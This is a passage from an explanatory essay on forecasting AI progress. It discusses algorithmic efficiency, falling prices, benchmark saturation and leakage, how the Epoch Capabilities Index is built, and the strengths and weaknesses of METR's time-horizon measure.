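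MIRI also measures catch-up, the speed at which developers reproduce a level of performance that someone has already reached. Distillation makes this much easier. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so the saving looks bigger than it is. Because distillation requires an existing model to copy from, a catch-up rate probably overstates how fast better methods raise the best performance available, which matters more for the date of human-level AI. However, distillation can't fully explain fast catch-up, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

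Sparse data can also produce absurd estimates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that fivefold gain in a month gives a gain of 5¹² (about 240 million) times a year. Statistical models avoid relying on one pair of AI systems, but they commonly assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

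*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the more basic problem that the compute saved by better algorithms may depend on how much compute developers use. It found that the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Epoch AI gives the gain as 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by about 2.6. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the gain would be well over 10,000-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for most of the total gain.

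If that is right, developers could appear to make rapid algorithmic progress just by using the same few ideas at larger scales, and slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress as well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* likewise puts the transformer's training gain at 10 to 50 times at large scale, while multi-query attention, a method that makes a finished model cheaper to run, brings no training gain.

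The experiments behind this result used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, though, so the conclusions about 10²³ FLOP extend the trend by five orders of magnitude. Capabilities also improved in the year before Epoch AI's survey without much growth in training compute, which the survey attributes more to better data. Companies now spend billions on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning. The author guesses that software progress is about 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×.

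### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. A model trained at the end of that year should perform as well as one trained with the old algorithms and 15 times the compute used at the start of the year.

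The table compares a low estimate of algorithmic progress (the historical 3× a year) with a high one (the 10× in Epoch AI's survey). It also shows what happens if growth in compute slows from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year, about the rate that better chips alone would provide. The last column uses the scaling law with a = 0.05.

| Growth in compute per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Growth over three years | Years to halve the reducible loss |
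|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 3,400× | 5.1 |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 125,000× | 3.5 |
| 1.5× | 3× | 4.5× | 91× | 9.2 |
| 1.5× | 10× | 15× | 3,400× | 5.1 |

The first and last rows give the same result. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, spending on compute could stop growing and effective compute would still rise as fast as it does today under the low estimate. Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress therefore matters as much to a forecast as uncertainty about whether the investment boom will last. The last two rows assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace when compute growth slows, which they would not if most gains depend on scale.

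Forecasters assume different growth rates. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses combined growth in compute and algorithms of about tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. With compute growing fivefold a year, that implies algorithmic progress of only twofold a year, at the bottom of the range in Epoch AI's survey. At 50-fold growth a year, the same thousandfold increase would take less than two years.

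### The price of a fixed level of performance

Prices are a more direct measure of efficiency because companies publish them but keep their training compute secret. Falling prices reflect cheaper chips and smaller profit margins as well as better methods. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024.

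The price per token can mislead, because reasoning models use many more tokens. If the price per token halves and a model uses three times as many, each answer costs 50% more. In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate that accounts for token use and found that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on a Portuguese technology site, the study tracked the cheapest model able to reach each score on five benchmarks since 2023, multiplying each model's price by the tokens it used. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer doctorate-level science questions with a certain accuracy for about $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could answer them with the same accuracy for $0.0004 each.

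The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the average fall in the Epoch AI study was 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter after two years. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until rivals catch up. Part of the fall would then reflect competition rather than lower costs. Developers may also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which would make prices for other work seem to fall faster than they do.

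*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a similarly uneven pattern, with prices falling almost 32-fold a year for high-performing models and 1.7-fold for the weakest. It also found that a substantial part of the apparent progress on some benchmarks came from using more expensive models, so the best available result can become more expensive even while the price of matching earlier results falls sharply.

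Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the whole market instead of its cheapest models. The method, common for computers, fits an equation to the list prices of hundreds of models:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how prices change when capability stays the same. By this measure, the price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%). This is a 1.7-fold annual reduction, far less than 13-fold. Almost all of the fall came from new models that were more capable at similar prices, not from companies cutting the prices of existing models. Half of it came in February and September 2025. From January to July 2026, the capability-adjusted price did not fall.

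Both studies can be right, because a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model can save far more than the average list price suggests, and newer models sometimes need fewer tokens for the same result, as in the FrontierMath example. Zhu's figure is uncertain, since removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data lowered the estimated fall to about 29% a year, though it left the ranking of models almost unchanged.

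In the first version of the paper, in August 2026, Zhu concluded that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Zhu withdrew the claim in the November revision. Zhu had measured each model's token use only once, in the summer of 2026, and had applied that measurement to earlier months, so the data can't show whether the price per task rose or fell. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's study. Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate remains the better evidence that the price of a completed task is falling, at least on questions like those in its five benchmarks.

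## Benchmarks and the combined capability score

Estimates of algorithmic progress and of falling prices both rely on comparing models' benchmark scores. A single benchmark can support such comparisons for a year or two, but it cannot show growth over a decade because scores cannot exceed 100%.

### Why every benchmark flattens

MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, has already reached this point. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, compared with 25% for random guessing, according to Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated, and AI companies have stopped reporting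 their MMLU scores.

Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge from early 2025, was still in the steep part of its curve in April 2026. The best score had risen from 13.4% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 44.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1, released just over a year later. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones grew about 5.2-fold. If it kept growing at that rate, the score would reach 81%, 96% and then 99% over the next three periods of the same length. Including the rise so far, the gains would be 31, 36, 15 and 3 points, so the score would follow an S-curve even though the ratio grew exponentially throughout.

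Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, went from nearly unsolved to saturated in 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at Tier 4's launch in July 2025 at about 5%. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, according to an OpenAI table reproduced by the software company Vellum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the benchmark as saturated, and even a much better model could gain at most 2.4 points on it.

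### Faulty questions, leaked answers and tuning

The two FrontierMath scores also come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a second version, which corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Under the old version a model could solve a faulty problem and get no credit, so part of the rise may reflect better marking. Better marking can't explain most of the rise, because even if 42% of Tier 4 was faulty and the best model of July 2025 had solved every faulty problem, its corrected score would have been under 50%. Each of the 43 problems is worth more than two percentage points, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is about four problems.

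SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of AI programming, has worse flaws. It asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software and checks the result with automatic tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports on an audit that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

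Faulty tests lower benchmark scores, and leaked answers raise them. If a test rejects correct solutions that differ from the original programmers' fix, a model that remembers that fix can still pass, so the last few points at the top of the scale may reflect memory more than skill.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively than others. If so, these models' scores understate how far they lag behind the best closed models. Developers may also publish only their most flattering results. A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best results of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model under two set-ups.

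### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Since Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, a longer record has to join several together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The version of June 2026 drew on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model one number, its capability C, and each benchmark two, a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic function, the formula for an S-curve, links them:

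expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero, so the expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues, whose method the index uses, compare this to chess, where players and puzzles can have ratings on the same scale.

The slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI's example uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI a slope of 0.21. A model has to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models of similar capability well but saturates quickly.

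To see how the index compares models that never took the same test, we can turn the formula round. If p is a model's score as a fraction, then

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Suppose there are two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, both with a slope of 0.1, and three models with these invented scores:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 100 |
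| B | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| C | not tested | 73% | 140 |

We arbitrarily set model A's capability at 100. It scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is also 100. Model B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it ln(0.88 / 0.12) / 0.1, or about 20, points above the difficulty, so its capability is 120. On the hard benchmark model B scores 27%, which puts it 10 points below the difficulty, so the difficulty is 130. Model C scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 10 points above the difficulty, so its capability is 140. Model C is therefore 40 points ahead of model A, although the two have no test in common.

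The comparison works only because model B took both tests and scored well away from 0% and 100% on each. A score near either extreme would reveal little about the difference in difficulty, since models with a wide range of capabilities would get much the same score. GPT-5 mini is a real example of a model that links two tests. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of school competition problems, and 19% on FrontierMath, so its results help show how much harder FrontierMath is.

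In practice the slopes are unknown too, and real scores contain noise. Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together, using a Bayesian method that finds the range of values consistent with all the scores. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It also runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards, which limits the effect of developers' selective reporting but doesn't remove the effect of tuning.

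A single score per model is still a simplification. Jaeho Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. A highly specialised model can excel in its own field and still get a low overall score. A high score doesn't guarantee useful work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither of the index's two leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

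### The record since GPT-4

The table shows some of the models that set a record. The values up to Claude Fable 5 come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
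| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | not given |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 174 | not given |

Because Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, a new result for one model can shift the scores of others. GPT-4 scores 125.8 in another edition of the data, and Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166. Differences of a point or two mean little anyway. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so we can't be confident which is better.

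The trend is much clearer than the ranking. Epoch AI fits a straight line through the record-setting reasoning models and finds a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. An earlier analysis, using data to December 2025, found a rise of about 15 points a year and dated the speed-up to April 2024. At 14 points a year, scores rise from 20% to 80% in about eleven months on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and in two and a half years on one as shallow as WeirdML. This fits the one to three years that benchmarks usually last.

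The latest record, 174, is above Epoch AI's trend line. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports this score for Claude Fable 5.2, and Zvi's *AI #195* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched it. Epoch AI fitted the line before GPT-6 Astra. The line reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174, so the record is at the top of that interval.

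Part of that jump from 167 to 174 may come from a change of method rather than progress. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes the switch to the present method, but the September trend used an older one.

*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticises how the new method treats perfect scores. The formula never quite reaches 100%, so Epoch AI replaces a perfect score with 99.9%. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 99.9% implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty level, while 99% would imply 22. A model's other scores pull the estimate back towards them, but the choice of replacement value matters more when a model has many perfect scores, and the newest models have the most.

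### What a point means

Each additional ECI point multiplies a model's ratio of right to wrong answers by a fixed factor, e^α, that depends on the benchmark. A year's progress of 14 points multiplies the ratio by about 3 on WeirdML and 19 on ARC-AGI. If a model scored 10% on both, its successor a year later would score about 25% on WeirdML and 68% on ARC-AGI.

The scale has no natural zero. Only the difference C − D appears in the formula, so Epoch AI could subtract 100 from every capability and every difficulty without changing any expected score. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, values it chose for convenience. A score twice as high therefore doesn't mean twice the capability, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C.

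The index's zero point is arbitrary, so neither "twice as capable" nor percentage growth has any meaning on it. Claude Fable 5.2's 174 is 1.4 times GPT-4's 126, but subtracting 100 from both scores would make it 2.8 times as high without changing the test results. The rate of 14 points a year also depends on the choice of scale. If Epoch AI had set its two reference models 40 points apart instead of 20, the same progress would be 28 points a year. We can still compare rates at different times, and the index rose more than twice as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones.

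Epoch AI says that in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the logistic formula. A more complicated curve could stretch the upper part of the scale and fit the same scores just as well, and the straight line would then bend upwards. However, Epoch AI doesn't give its statistical model release dates or training compute figures, so the method doesn't force newer models to score higher, let alone by the same amount each year.

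Steady linear growth on the index can also correspond to exponential growth on another measure. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index in 2025, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of this time horizon. If that relationship still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months.

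## The length of task that AI can complete

METR's time horizon is measured in hours, which have a natural zero, unlike the points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so its doubling time is meaningful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and set the success rate at 50%.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. The original set had 170 tasks, which Witkin's *Against the METR graph* divides into 66 single-step tasks that take people under half a minute, 97 software tasks that take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives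 "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical examples.

METR then pays software engineers to make timed attempts at the tasks, usually about four per task. It discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If two engineers take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

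Each model attempts each task several times. METR ignores how long the model takes and records only whether it succeeds. It then fits a logistic curve to the model's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the time in minutes that a person needs for the task, and p is the model's chance of success. A higher α means a more able model, and β determines how much the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β) minutes.

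A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. An α of 3.31 and a β of 0.405 reproduce both figures. With those values, the model would complete about 72% of tasks that take a person one hour and 33% of those that take 16 hours. Its chance of success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sudden drop at the horizon.

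### From four minutes to sixteen hours

The table gives METR's estimates for some leading models, mostly as Lee reports them. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the original set of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
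| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The horizon grew tenfold in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1, doubling every 6.3 months, and 18-fold in the 14 months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 3.4 months. The second rate is much less certain than it looks. With o1 kept at 40 minutes, the doubling time is 4.8 months at the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval and 2.1 months at the top. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

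The noise comes from a shortage of hard tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable on the 228-task set, so the figure for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound.

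METR published a new round of measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, although models did worse on tasks that need judgement than on coding.

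In a separate estimate, Benjamin Todd infers that the best public models have horizons of 30 to 40 hours, close to a working week. His chart, which Naam reproduces, bases this on Anthropic's internal capability index. The estimate assumes that the relationship between index scores and horizons among earlier models still holds for the newest ones, so it can't replace a test on tasks of that length.

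### Why published doubling times differ

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends mainly on the start date. The first three rows of the table come from METR's January 2026 release, which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on the enlarged set (METR, 2026). The last row is calculated from a remark by Thomas Kwa, a main author of the 2025 study, that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the study appeared.

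| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 3.6× |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 7× |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17× |
| Nine months from March 2025 | about 3.5 months | 11× |

A trend measured over a longer period averages out errors in the estimates for individual models but hides any recent change of pace. Trends over shorter periods depend on a few models, including those with the widest uncertainty intervals. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but that figure matches the pace since about 2023. METR's long-run estimate from the original study was six to seven months.

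The choice of period changes the forecast by about a year. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings. Counting from spring 2026, a model would reach that length in early 2027 at the fastest rate in the table and in early 2028 at the slowest. METR's original extrapolation gave 2030, so progress has been faster than the long-run trend implied. Several curves fit the same points, and the data don't show whether growth has moved to a new steady rate or is still speeding up.

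### What a horizon does not mean

A model's time horizon measures how much continuous human labour it can replace, at a 50% success rate. Many people read a 16-hour horizon as a claim that the model can work alone for 16 hours, but Kwa rejects this reading in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a METR note from January 2026. When a model succeeds, it usually finishes much faster than a person would.

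An employer also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are expensive or nobody can easily check the result. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work automated. A better model might need help half as often, but its remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

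Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI methods, objects mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to alarm at the result for Claude Mythos Preview, he points out that a model can exhaust METR's tasks at a 50% success rate and still have plenty of room to improve at 80% or 95%. This is a good reason not to treat the headline figure as a measure of dependable work, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend. In the chart of 80% horizons that Naam reproduces, the best model's horizon also grew roughly exponentially, from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview.

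The 80% series is not independent evidence, however. The logistic curve has only two parameters, so results on very hard tasks affect the estimate for easy ones. Kwa notes that doing better on tasks near a model's 20% horizon can lower its 80% horizon. The data can't support a 99% horizon at all, though the same formula would put Claude Opus 4.5's at about seven seconds. To measure one, METR would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

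Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. The method fails for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between the time a task takes humans and models' success on tests of video understanding. The price of a freelance programming job should roughly track the hours it requires, but OpenAI found no link between price and a model's success, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

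Very long horizons are also hard to define. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, while METR's earlier tasks were all self-contained. A "three-year horizon" could mean doing a three-year project with normal feedback from a manager or with no contact at all. METR's data could not distinguish the two because none of its tasks involved repeated exchanges with a person.

### Too few long tasks

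Shashwat Goel pointed out that only 14 tasks in the 2025 set took people between one and four hours. Frontier models' horizons passed through that range in 2025. Solving one more of these tasks would raise a model's score in that range by seven percentage points, so a little luck, or training on similar problems, could noticeably change its horizon.

Kwa largely accepts the criticism about individual models. He says METR chose quality over quantity because writing tasks and timing people on them is expensive, and that the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. He has no idea whether the true figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He defends the long-run trend because it spans several orders of magnitude. If a horizon grows 10,000-fold, it doubles 13.3 times. A factor-of-two error in the last measurement would add or remove one doubling, which would change the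 estimated doubling time by about 8%.

In METR's January 2026 update, the new estimates generally fell within the intervals from the original, smaller set of tasks. This suggests that the results don't depend on a handful of the original tasks, but it is weaker evidence than an independent replication because the two sets overlap. Comparisons between models released a few months apart remain unreliable because their intervals overlap heavily.

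### Who the human testers were

Witkin's sharpest criticism is that three people per task, drawn from one social network, are far too few and too unrepresentative to show how long the task takes software engineers in general. METR collected 563 attempts from 140 engineers for the full set of software tasks. The horizon study used 97 of those tasks and 286 successful attempts, or about three per task. METR recruited the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and they typically had over three years' experience or a degree from a leading university.

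He also objects that METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which could encourage slow work. But METR also offered bonuses for success and for finishing faster than everyone else, so they had an incentive to work quickly too. We can't tell from the pay rates alone which incentive was stronger.

The length of the horizon clearly depends on the group of people it is measured against. Kwa acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer. Measured against an expert who is ten times faster, a 16-hour horizon would shrink to 1.6 hours.

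An error of the same proportion at every task length would not change the doubling time, though. If every recorded time were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, and correcting them would lower the whole line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. With a doubling every four months, the best models would reach a given horizon about 13 months later than METR says. That delay matters to anyone deciding what to delegate today, but it is small over twenty years.

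*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) tests this argument with a reanalysis that accounts for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the tasks that no human tester had completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Including failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

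The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to stronger engineers, because the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. Horizons would then have grown faster than METR estimates. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this without more data and asked METR for it.

### Tasks that nobody timed properly

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, in some cases because too few people had succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead. Random errors in these estimates matter little, because some are too high and others too low. Kwa reports that adding random noise to the human times barely changed METR's results.

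His colleague Tom Cunningham raised a harder problem. Most of the longer tasks have no real timings, so a consistent error in estimating their length would affect recent models much more than early ones. If METR had put the longest tasks at twice their true length but timed the short ones correctly, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 6 hours instead of 12, and the doubling time since o1 would be 4.4 months instead of 3.4. Most of the apparent speed-up since GPT-4 would remain. If METR had instead underestimated the long tasks, the true speed-up would be larger than it appears. The tasks METR added in November are longer still, which makes accurate estimates even more important.

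### Public answers and tidy tasks

Some of the tasks may also have been in the models' training data. METR acknowledges that about 34% of the software tasks in the full collection have public solutions. Witkin traced 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks used in the horizon study. Eleven of these had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

If remembering solutions helped old and new models equally, METR would overestimate their horizons but still measure about the right growth rate. Newer models may have seen more of the solutions, which would make growth look faster than it was. Kwa adds that companies train models extensively on problems that software can mark, so METR would have to write more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overestimating how well models do real work.

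METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They don't require cooperation with other people, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment usually changes only when the model acts. Kwa and colleagues rated 16 kinds of "messiness" in the tasks that take people at least a minute. No model they tested succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of these tasks. Witkin thinks this should have been the study's main result.

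That figure is a fair warning about how much difficulty tidy tasks leave out, but it is poor evidence of what current models can do, because it describes models from March 2025 and earlier, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. METR's more open-ended tasks partly address the complaint about tidy tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the change but said that much more work was needed to understand how models perform on such tasks.

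### A tenfold rise is not always the same gain

Even with perfect human times, METR's formula would still rest on the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in October 2026 using METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models, including Claude Mythos Preview.

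For comparison, they used a version of METR's formula in which β is the same for every model. Their simpler alternative replaces log₂ t with a flexible curve, f:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The curve converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI, and all 26 models share it. It is a spline, made of several smoothly joined pieces. It can be steep in one place and almost flat in another, but it can never fall, so longer tasks can't become easier on average.

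A fuller model gives every task its own difficulty. It starts from the difficulty that f predicts for the task's length, then adjusts it for the task's group and for the task itself. A two-hour task can therefore be easier than a one-hour task if the AI models' results show that it is. The fuller model also accounts for how repeated attempts tend to end the same way. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Ten runs of one AI model on one task therefore provide much less information than ten separate tests.

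Both alternatives had better average scores than METR's formula on all 12 measures of predictive accuracy. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 groups of tasks into five parts, fitted each formula to four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. For most individual AI models the differences were too small to be conclusive, and the gains came largely from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

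This is because the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so the time a person needs for a task there is a poor predictor of how hard it will be for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of length adds 0.2 units of difficulty in the flat stretch and 1 unit above it. Going from 3 minutes to 30 then adds about 0.7 units, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours adds 3.3. Both are tenfold increases in length, but the second requires about five times as much improvement.

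METR's chart shows those two increases as equal. An AI model with a 15-minute horizon may look almost four times as capable as one with a 4-minute horizon, but under the fuller statistical model there is little difference between their chances of success on tasks of any length. For several AI models from the GPT-4 period, the revised horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new methods give nearly the same success curves, so the flat stretch doesn't account for the recent horizons of several hours.

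METR's published figures track ability very well, even if the hours attached to them are sometimes wrong. Nguyen and Fithian took the ability score, α, that their fuller model gave each AI and rescaled it to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores accounted for 99.6% of the variation in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale. METR's formula uses an AI's results on all the tasks, so one flat stretch doesn't distort the ability score much, though it does distort the conversion of that score into minutes.

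Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's series. None of these formulas uses release dates, so the trend doesn't come from assuming that newer models are better. Nguyen and Fithian do assume that the tasks are representative and that METR measured human times well, so their study doesn't answer Witkin's criticism.

Their result makes extrapolation to longer tasks riskier. The data they used stop at tasks of about 30 hours, and they see no reason why the line relating a task's length to its difficulty should stay straight beyond that. If the line is nearly flat between a week and a month, a modest improvement in ability could move horizons from a week to a month. If it is unusually steep, horizons could grow much more slowly even while models keep improving at the same pace.

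## Whether the capability curve is exponential

METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) give different pictures of much the same progress. Naam applies the rule of thumb that links them, about five index points per doubling, to the 80% horizon:

horizon = H₀ × 2^((ECI − ECI₀) / 5)

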